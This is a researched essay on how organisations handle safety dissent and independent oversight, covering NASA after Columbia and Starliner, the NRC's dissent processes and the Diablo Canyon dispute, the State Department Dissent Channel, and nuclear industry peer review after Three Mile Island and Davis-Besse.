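On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The engineers assessing the damage did not know exactly where the foam had struck, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

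The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures. When nobody claimed one, she had the request to the Defense Department cancelled. Rodney Rocha, an engineer on the assessment team, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to colleagues and never sent it. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, and this time it was circular, because they needed evidence of danger to get the pictures that would have provided it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts.

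*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, quotes the board's recommendation that NASA give the shuttle an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board had in mind something like the US Navy's arrangements for submarines, which separate the people who rule on safety from those who run the project.

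### The authority NASA built

NASA first tried a system of "warrant holders", experts with agency-wide authority over particular technical subjects. According to Hyde and colleagues, it then moved closer to Goddard's existing practice, in which the engineering and safety departments supply people to a project but keep their own funding and chain of command. The agency also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its specialists run their own tests and analyses on other programmes' problems, which helps an engineer in Boisjoly's position, who has a serious worry but not the data to back it.

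NASA's (2023) governance policy recognises three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Their authority comes from the Administrator, who heads the agency, and is formally delegated down to named individuals on each project. For a project to take a safety risk, the relevant technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, the people who will bear it (or their representatives) must agree to take it, and the programme manager must formally accept it. Under these rules, Challenger's launch would, at least on paper, have required the agreement of an engineer with no stake in the schedule and of someone speaking for the crew.

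The separation was never as complete as the board wanted. Under the 2023 policy, the associate administrator, one step below the top of the agency, oversaw both the technical authorities and the directorates that run the missions.

### How a formal dissent climbs

Someone who still disagrees can use a procedure that NASA called the "dissenting opinion" until 2020 and now calls "formal dissent". Hyde and colleagues describe it as open to any individual or organisation, whatever their seniority, provided that a decision exists, that the disagreement rests on a clear rationale, and that the dissenter believes the decision is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management. It then goes as follows:

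1. The dissenter asks explicitly for the procedure, usually through the technical authority for the subject. That person tries to settle the matter within the project, and guides the dissenter through the process if that fails.
2. The two sides set down the facts on which they agree, then their respective positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management, which decides.
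4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal to the level above, and so on up to the Administrator. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing at any level.
5. An official who rejects the dissent must explain why, both to the dissenter and to everyone above them in the chain. The technical authority makes sure that the outcome goes on record.

NASA forbids retaliation at every stage. The procedure is aimed at the level of management where the Challenger warning stopped. Objections must be passed upwards with the reasons for them, which makes it hard for a middle manager to keep them quiet.

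Filing a formal dissent is a demanding step, though. An early set of NASA training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, warned that a dissenting opinion "is a big deal!" and that "I can live with it" did not count as one. Goddard's engineers call disputes that drag on "churn". Hyde and colleagues report that the most common kind arises when a programme has accepted a risk, people still strongly disagree, and nobody has filed a dissent to force a ruling. *Stifling Dissent*, a survey of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which using one had changed a policy or made an agency seriously reconsider. Successes may be less visible than failures, particularly if the threat of a formal dissent is enough to get an engineer a hearing.

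Another problem is that engineers can formally dissent only from a decision that has already been made. Until then, they can raise a concern with management or the technical authority, but they cannot force anyone above the project to rule on it. In the 2024 Starliner case, NASA took eleven weeks to reach a decision.

### Starliner in orbit

Boeing's Starliner took off on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, on a test flight to the International Space Station that was to last eight to fourteen days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters and Starliner docked. *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reports that ground tests showed a Teflon part swelled when hot and restricted the flow of propellant, but nobody could predict how much firing the thrusters would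 tolerate on the way home.

A week and a half before NASA decided to bring the Starliner capsule back empty, Russ DeLoach, its head of safety and mission assurance, told reporters that he was "hyper-focused" on combating organisational silence. Officials responded to rumours of formal dissents by saying that they had not yet reached a consensus about what to do, so there was nothing to dissent from. NASA's leaders made the decision on 24 August, unanimously by their account. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said of the debates that he "wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

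The investigators NASA appointed in February 2025 heard a different account when they interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, about how the organisation had worked. NASA released their 311-page report on 19 February 2026. One interviewee told them "There was yelling in meetings" (quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, 2026), and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Roulette (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes an official who saw no "clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". Timing may explain part of the contradiction, because the investigators placed the worst meetings early in the mission and wrote that things improved after Boeing changed some of its key people.

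Michael Roberto, a management scholar who had studied the Columbia disaster, saw the same pattern in Starliner. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces an extract describing managers at NASA and Boeing who seemed ready to bring the crew home on Starliner before they had heard everyone out. Even the technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored. Some people stopped trying, and one interviewee recalled colleagues saying "Why bother?" about a leader who was "driving in one direction". The investigators called this organisational silence, which DeLoach had said he was fighting.

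Some participants also felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The same reversal defeated the engineers in 1986 and 2003. The officials were right that, under NASA's rules, there was no decision to dissent from, but the programme did have a default plan. A few weeks into the flight, Stich had told reporters that the plan was still to return the astronauts on Starliner, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Managers can let such a plan guide every meeting without formally adopting it, which leaves an engineer who opposes it with no decision to appeal.

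### Did the safeguards work?

The outcome is the first evidence that they did. NASA's leaders overrode the programme's evident preference and Boeing's stated confidence in its capsule, at considerable cost and embarrassment, because they could not quantify the risk. In 1986, such uncertainty had counted in favour of launching. The technical authorities may have felt ignored, but the investigators found that "governance intervention" had secured more data analysis before the final decision. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, sat in on meetings during the flight and, as The Spokesman-Review reports, commended the choice to put the astronauts' safety first.

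On the way down, a thruster on the crew capsule failed. Officials said that night that a backup had taken over and that Wilmore and Williams would have been safe aboard. The investigators later pointed out that only one thruster still controlled that axis, and losing it would have killed anyone aboard. Both statements can be true, because the astronauts would probably have survived, but NASA still had good reason not to put them on that flight.

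NASA also had an option it had lacked with the shuttle, since SpaceX's Crew Dragon could bring the two astronauts home. That makes Starliner an easier test of NASA's handling of dissent than it looks, because people listen to bad news more readily when they can do something about it. In 1986 NASA could have heeded the engineers simply by postponing a launch, but in 2003 proof of a hole in the wing would have left it with only desperate options.

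NASA could bring the capsule back empty because it had deliberately paid for two spacecraft and so had a spare. But wanting to keep both providers made people reluctant to do so. The investigators listed the commercial crew programme's desire for two successful providers among the root causes, because it had led people to accept more risk. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, conceded in a statement published by NASA that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

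The case that the safeguards failed rests mostly on what happened before the crewed launch. Even before the first uncrewed flight in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might run hotter than their qualification limits allowed. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. Aerospace America quotes Isaacman as saying that the inquiries into those flights often stopped short of the actual cause or accepted the trouble as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for a crewed flight without having resolved the heat problem. This is the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described, and NASA's managers had been reading about it for twenty years. NASA's rules required the technical authorities to agree to the risk, so either they agreed or the rule was not followed, and both possibilities count against the veto as a safeguard.

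One likely reason is that NASA's engineers knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing owned Starliner, and NASA bought rides on it under fixed-price contracts, with what the investigators called a "hands-off approach". NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, reached a similar view in June 2026. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* describes early overconfidence in Boeing and a failure to use even NASA's limited rights to the company's flight-simulator data. Engineers can use a veto only against dangers they can see in the contractor's data. The schedule probably made matters worse by discouraging long investigations. According to The Space Review, the official launch date was less than six months away for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight.

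NASA also failed to declare a mishap. Its most serious category, Type A, includes an unexpected departure from controlled flight, which fairly describes what happened on the approach to the station. NASA had designated the uncrewed 2019 flight a "high visibility close call", but in 2024 it made no such declaration while the capsule was in orbit. It took 21 months to classify the 2024 flight as Type A, a delay the auditors blamed on ambiguous rules.

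The safety panel found that the omission left NASA and Boeing staff unsure who had the authority to decide and who owned the risk, according to SpaceQ, a Canadian space news outlet. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, thought a prompt declaration after docking would have dramatically improved how NASA handled the question of the crew's return. It would also have given doubters an official acknowledgement that the original plan no longer stood, which the dissent procedure did not provide.

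The investigators' account also has weaknesses. They interviewed people who already knew how the flight had ended, and frustrated engineers may remember the shouting better than the routine meetings. Boeing had a say in the redactions, which are heaviest in the technical chapters. Isaacman had little reason to protect the previous leadership, and he had flown twice on Crew Dragon, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes. But the team finished its report before he took office, and its findings on NASA's lax oversight match those of the auditors.

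On balance, the safeguards helped in August 2024 but did very little before then. The formal dissent procedure contributed little because, by the officials' own account, there was nothing yet to use it on. It mattered more that people outside the programme could insist on further analysis and that senior leaders were willing to wait for it. An agency that relies on such leaders will do worse under leaders who are unwilling to wait.

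NASA has since begun to change the rules. The safety panel asked it to require a prompt declaration after any anomaly that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA agreed to the auditors' request for clearer mishap categories. In a May 2026 reorganisation, NASA made its associate administrator chief engineer as well, and had the mission directorates report directly to the Administrator. The lead engineering authority now has a higher rank, but it will be independent of schedule and cost, as the Columbia board wanted, only if the associate administrator is not also responsible for them.

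## Written disagreement at the US nuclear regulator

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, can formally object to a document while it is still a draft, through a process called non-concurrence. NASA engineers can file a formal dissent only after a decision has been made. NRC staff can also challenge a position the agency has already taken, by filing a differing professional opinion. They use the two routes at most about ten times a year, and in March 2026 the NRC sharply cut the time it allows for answering objections.

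### Before and after a decision

NRC staff pass draft reports and licensing papers from one person to the next for agreement. According to NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, any employee with a role in writing or reviewing a document can submit a written objection, called a non-concurrence. The employee gives their reasons and a proposed alternative on a form, and their immediate supervisor adds comments. A manager then writes the agency's evaluation and records what will change, if anything. The form stays with the draft, so whoever signs the document sees the objection. The employee can ask for the form to be made public. No independent panel reviews the objection, but an employee whose objection is rejected can file a differing professional opinion once the agency has issued the document.

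The second route is more elaborate. Until the recent revision, the NRC (2023) directive normally required an employee or contractor to try informal discussion first. They then described the agency's position, their own view and the likely consequences if the agency did nothing. They could also suggest colleagues for the review panel. Someone who feared exposure could file through a manager who agreed to act for them, but the NRC did not accept wholly anonymous opinions.

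The programme manager checked that the opinion was eligible and sometimes tried to broker a quick settlement. If that failed, a panel of NRC specialists with no stake in the disputed position reviewed the opinion and wrote a report with recommendations. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, then had to give the employee a written decision with reasons. The goal was to finish within 135 business days, or about six months. Employees could appeal to the executive director for operations, who heads the NRC's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners, with a goal of another 77 business days. If the employee asked for publication, managers reviewed the file for release after the case closed.

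The panel was more independent than the official it advised. In the Diablo Canyon case, that official headed the office whose position the opinion challenged. The NRC sent him the opinion, and he was also responsible for setting up the panel.

### The Diablo Canyon earthquake dispute

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In November 2008 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told the NRC about a newly discovered fault roughly a mile from the plant. By January 2011 PG&E had calculated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the ground about 70% harder than one of the plant's three benchmark earthquakes, which had an assumed peak acceleration of 0.4 g (0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity). That is about 0.68 g, so PG&E argued that the three faults were already covered by the analysis of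 another benchmark, a large earthquake on the offshore Hosgri fault with an assumed peak of 0.75 g.

Peck thought this comparison was misleading. The Hosgri analysis assumed stronger shaking at ground level but made more forgiving assumptions about how much that shaking would stress the equipment. *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (2015) gives the example of the control rod mechanisms on top of the reactor, where the 0.4 g analysis predicted about twice as much stress as the Hosgri one. Peck calculated that putting the new ground motion into the stricter 0.4 g analysis would push some equipment far past its limits. That would not prove the equipment would fail in an earthquake, but his complaint was that PG&E had not shown what its licence required it to show, and that the NRC was letting the reactors run anyway.

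In January 2012 Peck refused to concur with an inspection report that accepted PG&E's reasoning. The NRC's chairman, Macfarlane (2014), later sent Congress the full record. Peck's supervisor wrote that the facts were not in dispute, and that although the concern had "overtones of safety, the actual questions are procedural". The agency answered that the stricter analysis combined the old ground motion with very conservative assumptions, so using the new motion in it would give a result with no technical justification. The NRC would deal with the question through a licence amendment that PG&E had requested, and would not cite the company for the violation Peck alleged. It did change the sentence he objected to, attributing the conclusion to "the staff" instead of "the inspectors".

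The technical part of that answer is reasonable, but the amendment was weak support. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, drawing on internal emails, reports that NRC reviewers found PG&E's request unacceptable and planned to reject it. In June 2012 NRC staff scheduled a meeting to decide on a proposal that PG&E withdraw the request, and the company did so that autumn. Peck says the agency had also concluded in August 2011 that PG&E must check the new data against all three benchmarks. This evidence favours Peck on whether the NRC was following its own rules, but it does not settle whether the plant was safe.

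Peck filed a differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013. Emails and schedules in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* document how the agency handled it. Peck objected to one proposed panel member, who worked in the same division as the specialist largely responsible for the agency's position. The replacement came from that division too, and Peck accepted him on the understanding that the specialist would have no input. The office head decided the case 302 days after the NRC accepted it, when the agency's goal was 120 calendar days. Managers attributed the extensions to staff leave, a government shutdown, competing work, the complexity of the issue, and the need for more information from PG&E.

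The panel and the office head both ruled against Peck. Peck appealed, and on 9 September 2014 the executive director upheld the decision, finding that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method", the Santa Barbara Independent reported. The process took nearly fourteen months, and the reactors stayed licensed throughout.

Peck had asked for publication, but the Associated Press obtained his opinion and reported on it before the NRC released anything. The agency published the case file the day after the appeal decision. PG&E released its own favourable earthquake study within an hour of the NRC's announcement.

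That September Peck wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* that the agency had "carefully considered my recommendations". Four months later he told Senator Boxer that the NRC had been "more focused on justifying past decisions" than on the issues he raised. Both descriptions fit the record. The NRC answered him repeatedly and at length, but everyone who ruled on his objection worked for the organisation whose past decisions he was questioning. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, also made much the same objection in a petition that the agency was still dealing with in 2017.

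### Fear of filing

The 2023 directive forbids reprisals and bars managers from counting a dissent against anyone in a performance appraisal. The NRC wrote it partly in response to its inspector general's surveys of safety culture, a government-wide staff survey, and a 2018 study of "reprisal and chilling effect" among employees who raise concerns. So more than forty years after its founding, the agency was treating employees' fear for their careers as a problem to manage.

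Peck's own experience was unlikely to reassure colleagues. He told the programme manager that the specialist behind the agency's position had made allegations about him to the inspector general over the Diablo Canyon dispute, and that the inspector general had cleared him. Friends of the Earth notes that he moved to the NRC's training centre nine months after his non-concurrence. The timing doesn't prove that the non-concurrence led to the move, and he may have wanted to go, but a colleague deciding whether to file a dissent would probably notice it.

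Morale has also worsened. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, note that the NRC ranked first among federal agencies of its size for staff satisfaction from 2007 to 2010, and 23rd out of 26 in 2023. That ranking measures general satisfaction, so it is only weak evidence about fear. Employees submitted 63 differing professional opinions between 2008 and mid-2025, fewer than four a year. This number is just as hard to interpret, because most disagreements may end in an informal conversation, as the NRC intends, or some employees may decide that filing isn't worth the risk.

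### The 2026 revision

The pressure for change came partly from Congress. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the building of reactors, required the NRC to report on possible improvements to its oversight. One improvement it had to assess was making a differing opinion's effect on decisions and schedules proportionate to its importance for safety. An executive order in May 2025 called for wider reform of the NRC. Mike King, the executive director for operations, gave Nuclear News two further reasons in *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026): the agency had been slow to resolve disagreements, and "many of these issues are not all that safety significant".

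Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days on average, and the NRC now aims to finish them in 11 to 15. It has also replaced its 135-day goal for differing professional opinions with one of 11 to 21 business days. *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), an NRC report to Congress, had proposed longer targets of 20 and 30 days. Two trial non-concurrences averaged 7.5 days.

Sensible administrative changes account for some of the time saved. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and they first check whether the agency has already answered the same point. At Diablo Canyon, having dedicated staff could have prevented the delays caused by competing work. A faster review can also help a dissenter who is right, because a differing professional opinion challenges a position already in force, and a slow review leaves a mistaken position in place for longer. But the Diablo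 Canyon panel also waited for information from PG&E and added a peer review, and 21 business days leaves little time for either.

The larger change is a screen that rates each objection by its significance for safety. Before, the programme manager mainly checked whether an objection was eligible. In the version the NRC described to Congress, staff rate each objection low, medium or high. They send high-rated objections to other procedures designed for serious problems, examine medium-rated ones for gaps in the rules or possible violations, and record and close low-rated ones with no further action.

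Screening concerns by significance makes sense if staff can judge significance at the start, but that is often what they disagree about. In 1986 Roger Boisjoly could not say how much more dangerous cold made the shuttle's seals, and screening based on established evidence might have given his concern a low rating. Peck's case is harder to rate. His supervisor called the questions procedural, and Peck himself noted in his summary that there was no immediate or significant safety issue, which suggests a low rating. But he was also alleging a violation, which suggests a medium one. A low rating would have meant no panel and no lengthy published answer.

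Former NRC commissioners and staff discussed the system at a workshop in June 2025. One recalled that the agency might have missed many significant concerns without differing professional opinions. Participants nevertheless wanted the effort spent on each case to reflect its importance, and some insisted that issues "need to be addressed, not dismissed". They also worried about whether managers could judge which issues were important. One said that managers today often lack the technical depth to understand decisions based on risk. Another complaint was that opinions languished because managers "aren't technical enough to quash staff". Managers who lack expertise can therefore let a weak objection drag on, but once they have a quick way to close cases, they can also dismiss a good one. The group leaned towards management's view of the problem, since 20 of the 26 former posts that Lutz and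 Cole list were commissioner or management posts.

The NRC would struggle to find out from experience whether its screen was failing. Suppose it receives ten objections a year, one in twenty concerns a serious hazard, and the screen wrongly closes a fifth of the serious ones. It would then lose one serious warning every ten years on average, and might not notice until there was an accident. Having outsiders reread the closed files would be a better test, and with so few cases they could read all of them.

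The NRC told Congress that its new process would eliminate appeals, which had offered some protection against a bad first decision. Of the 63 opinions since 2008, employees had appealed 25, and only one appeal had changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals were not worth the resources. Whether they were depends on what the one successful appeal was about, which the NRC did not explain. The low success rate could mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, or that executive directors seldom overrule the senior managers who work for them.

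Outsiders can't always judge how well the agency answers an objection. In February, King (2026) asked the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* to approve fewer hours of plant inspection and a change in which minor findings inspectors record. Somebody had filed a non-concurrence against the change to the findings. King gave it to the commissioners with the response, as the system intends, but in an enclosure closed to the public. The commissioners approved the proposal on 25 March, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman for non-concurrences, among other records of how the agency was rewriting its rules.

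### A cable from Kabul

The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the arguments over the Vietnam War, is much simpler, with no panel to investigate whether the dissenter is right. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy sends a message to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who circulate it to the Secretary and other senior officials. The dissenter is entitled to a substantive reply.

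On 13 July 2021, 23 Americans at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that Afghan forces could collapse soon after the US withdrawal, planned for completion by 31 August. They urged the department to speed up preparations for an evacuation. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, read the cable and replied. Kabul fell on 15 August, when the evacuation was still in its early stages, and crowds ran onto the airport's runway.

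The cable's effect is hard to judge. On 14 July, the day after the embassy staff sent it, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States. Officials must have been planning those flights already, and Blinken later told Congress that the department was already doing several of the things the cable recommended. The first flight landed in Virginia on 30 July. The dissenters may have added urgency, but they clearly did not get an evacuation on the scale needed the following month. They were also too optimistic about timing, since the collapse came before the withdrawal was complete.

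The department kept the cable confidential, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed it in 2023. The department let members read it, with the signatories' names hidden, only after the committee's chairman threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. Secrecy may well make diplomats more willing to write, but it also prevents the public from comparing the warning with Blinken's reply, the way anyone can compare Peck's opinion with the NRC's answers.

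## Peer review of nuclear power plants

In nuclear power, a useful warning often comes from another company's plant, but before 1979 American utilities had no dependable way to pass one on. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year led them to start reviewing each other's plants in confidence, alongside the NRC's public inspections. Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid.

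### The warning before Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. Another instrument made the cooling system look too full. The operators therefore cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half the core melted.

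The same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. No harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they stopped the leak after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the company and the NRC had both investigated the 1977 incident, but neither had told other utilities what their operators should do.

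### Reviewers on loan from other utilities

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* includes INPO's own detailed but naturally favourable account of how it works. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has always belonged to INPO. Members' dues cover most of its annual budget of about $110 million. Utilities lend it about a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

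Plants must report their mishaps to INPO, within six working days for the most urgent, and its analysts send the lessons to every other plant, which nobody did after the 1977 incident. Unlike NASA's reporting system for pilots, INPO can also require action. Members must act on its recommendations for the two most serious grades of report, and visiting teams check that they have.

The visits come about every two years. A full peer review, with a team of 18 to 25, alternates with a smaller visit by a core team of four, to which INPO adds people for weaker plants. Before arriving, reviewers study the plant's data, and some of them watch work during a refuelling shutdown or another busy period. On site they compare maintenance, engineering, training and many other areas with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the law, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives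 the plant an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5, and the team briefs the utility's chief executive in person. Team members also pass on hunches about problems that haven't yet affected the plant's performance, which an auditor working from a checklist could not easily do.

This review is only partly independent. An engineer on loan from another utility doesn't report to the managers of the plant under review. But INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of companies that it grades, and those companies fund INPO. A council of outsiders advises the board but cannot overrule it.

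After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) as a counterpart to INPO. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres and follows WANO's programme in its full peer reviews.

### Why rivals police each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees summed up the arrangement in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them. A badly run plant therefore threatened companies that had no control over it. Most utilities were also regional monopolies then, so they lost little by helping one another.

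Rees described how INPO used this shared interest at a private annual conference for chief executives. Its president told them how each plant had scored, so an executive with a poor score had to face the colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. If a utility does not respond to criticism, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership.

The scores affect what utilities pay for insurance. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively, which takes the results into account in what it charges members. A company cannot go without cover, because the NRC requires plants to carry property insurance.

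These pressures can work slowly. Rees found that INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding control-room staff asleep on duty. INPO's president then sent a scathing assessment to the company, whose top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's ability to persuade depended partly on the regulator's backing.

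The drawback of this arrangement is secrecy. INPO tells members not to distribute its reports outside their companies or use them in lawsuits. It argues that plant staff speak frankly because they trust it to keep what they say private. This is plausible, and NASA removes pilots' names from their reports for similar reasons. But NASA publishes the reports, whereas people who live near a reactor cannot look up its INPO score, and researchers cannot easily test whether low scores predict trouble.

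Despite the secrecy, if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner does not tell the NRC, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out.

### The NRC's resident inspectors

The NRC provides a second, public check. It stations at least two inspectors at every operating plant to watch the daily work, and specialists from its regional offices visit to examine particular subjects. Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside AI companies in a somewhat similar way, but the NRC also has the legal power to fine a plant's owner or order a shutdown.

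INPO's reviewers assess how well people run a plant, while the NRC's inspectors mainly check whether it meets federal requirements. The NRC publishes its findings and grades them green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious.

### Safer plants, for several reasons

By the industry's count, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. In his February 2026 proposal to cut inspections, King reported that events and faults with a significant potential to lead to core damage had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 had averaged roughly half their 2000–2004 level, despite a slight recent rise.

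INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but no one can say how much. Every American utility belongs to it, so members can't be compared with non-members. The NRC also imposed new requirements after Three Mile Island, and utilities stood to earn more from reactors that ran without interruption. King attributes the later improvement to plant modifications, better maintenance, extra safety equipment and the removal of parts whose failure alone could shut a reactor down. Even an INPO executive, Jeff Place, gives utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

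The closure of 13 reactors since 2000 may also have improved the averages. King found much the same trend when his staff counted events per reactor, but that doesn't correct for this if the weaker plants closed.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse, a steel lid more than six inches thick closes the vessel that holds the fuel. Nozzles pass through the lid, and the cooling water inside contains boric acid, which can eat away carbon steel if it leaks out and stays liquid. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid, by chance according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the water, and the lining had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems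 had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit of the NRC's handling of the case, traces the warning signs to 1998. Leakage that FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, could not account for rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. A faulty valve explained much of the increase, but after the company repaired it in 1999, the rate settled at two and a half to four times the old level. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but they then cleaned boric acid off them 28 times in under three years. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged repeatedly, and some contained rust. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine maintenance job, a clear example of normalisation of deviance.

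The NRC's resident inspectors knew about these signs but did not know they could mean the lid was corroding. A FirstEnergy official told investigators that during refuelling in 2000 he had shown one inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the report and said he would not have thought the condition significant. The other inspector said he would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting. The company recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not.

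Several of the NRC's practices made the signs easier to overlook. The leak was below the legal limit of one gallon a minute for leaks of unknown origin. The agency gave the plant less attention because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was empty for long periods. In 2000 the NRC told inspectors to leave minor issues out of their reports, and the leak disappeared from the public record. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole.

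The industry and the NRC had also shared a mistaken assumption. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 they agreed a leaking nozzle was unlikely to corrode a lid badly, because someone would notice the leak first. This was a common-cause failure, because the company and its regulator could both see the acid and reach the same reassuring conclusion.

Much less is public about what INPO saw. The corrosion went undetected for at least four years, so if INPO visited about as often then as it does now, at least one of its teams probably came during that time. Either the reviewers missed the danger or their warning did not lead the company to deal with it, and INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which.

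### A delayed shutdown

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which could have made a nozzle snap off. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. Going by GAO's figures for the previous refuelling, each extra day of shutdown would have cost the company over half a million dollars in replacement power.

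NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the reactor by December, but the agency then accepted a mid-February shutdown instead. It had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it used rules written for licence amendments. Its estimate of the risk was higher than it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought even that was too low. The NRC did not explain the decision for more than a year. It had also relied on what FirstEnergy told it, and in 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and past inspections. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement that spared it prosecution.

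The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months from mid-February before the lid failed. The earliest failure date, in mid-April, was only about two weeks after FirstEnergy's preferred shutdown date. If the company had refuelled in March without properly cleaning and examining the lid, as in 2000, the reactor might have restarted and run for another two years, well past 13 months. The warning from Oconee may therefore have prevented an accident, even though the NRC was looking for cracks and did not expect a hole.

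Repairs, other work and replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $640 million over the two years before Davis-Besse restarted. The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and taught its inspectors about boric acid. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leakage and corrosion.

GAO thought that a decline in a company's approach to safety could still go undetected, and wanted the NRC to develop a way to spot the early signs. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing plants. INPO does examine management and safety culture, but it reports its conclusions privately.

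### Fewer public inspections

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a revised version of King's proposal. It reduces baseline inspections, the routine ones that every plant receives however good its record. The agency's summary, NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, puts the total reduction at 38%, including changes made in 2025 and related cuts to security inspections. King had given these annual figures for a plant site:

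| Inspection area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
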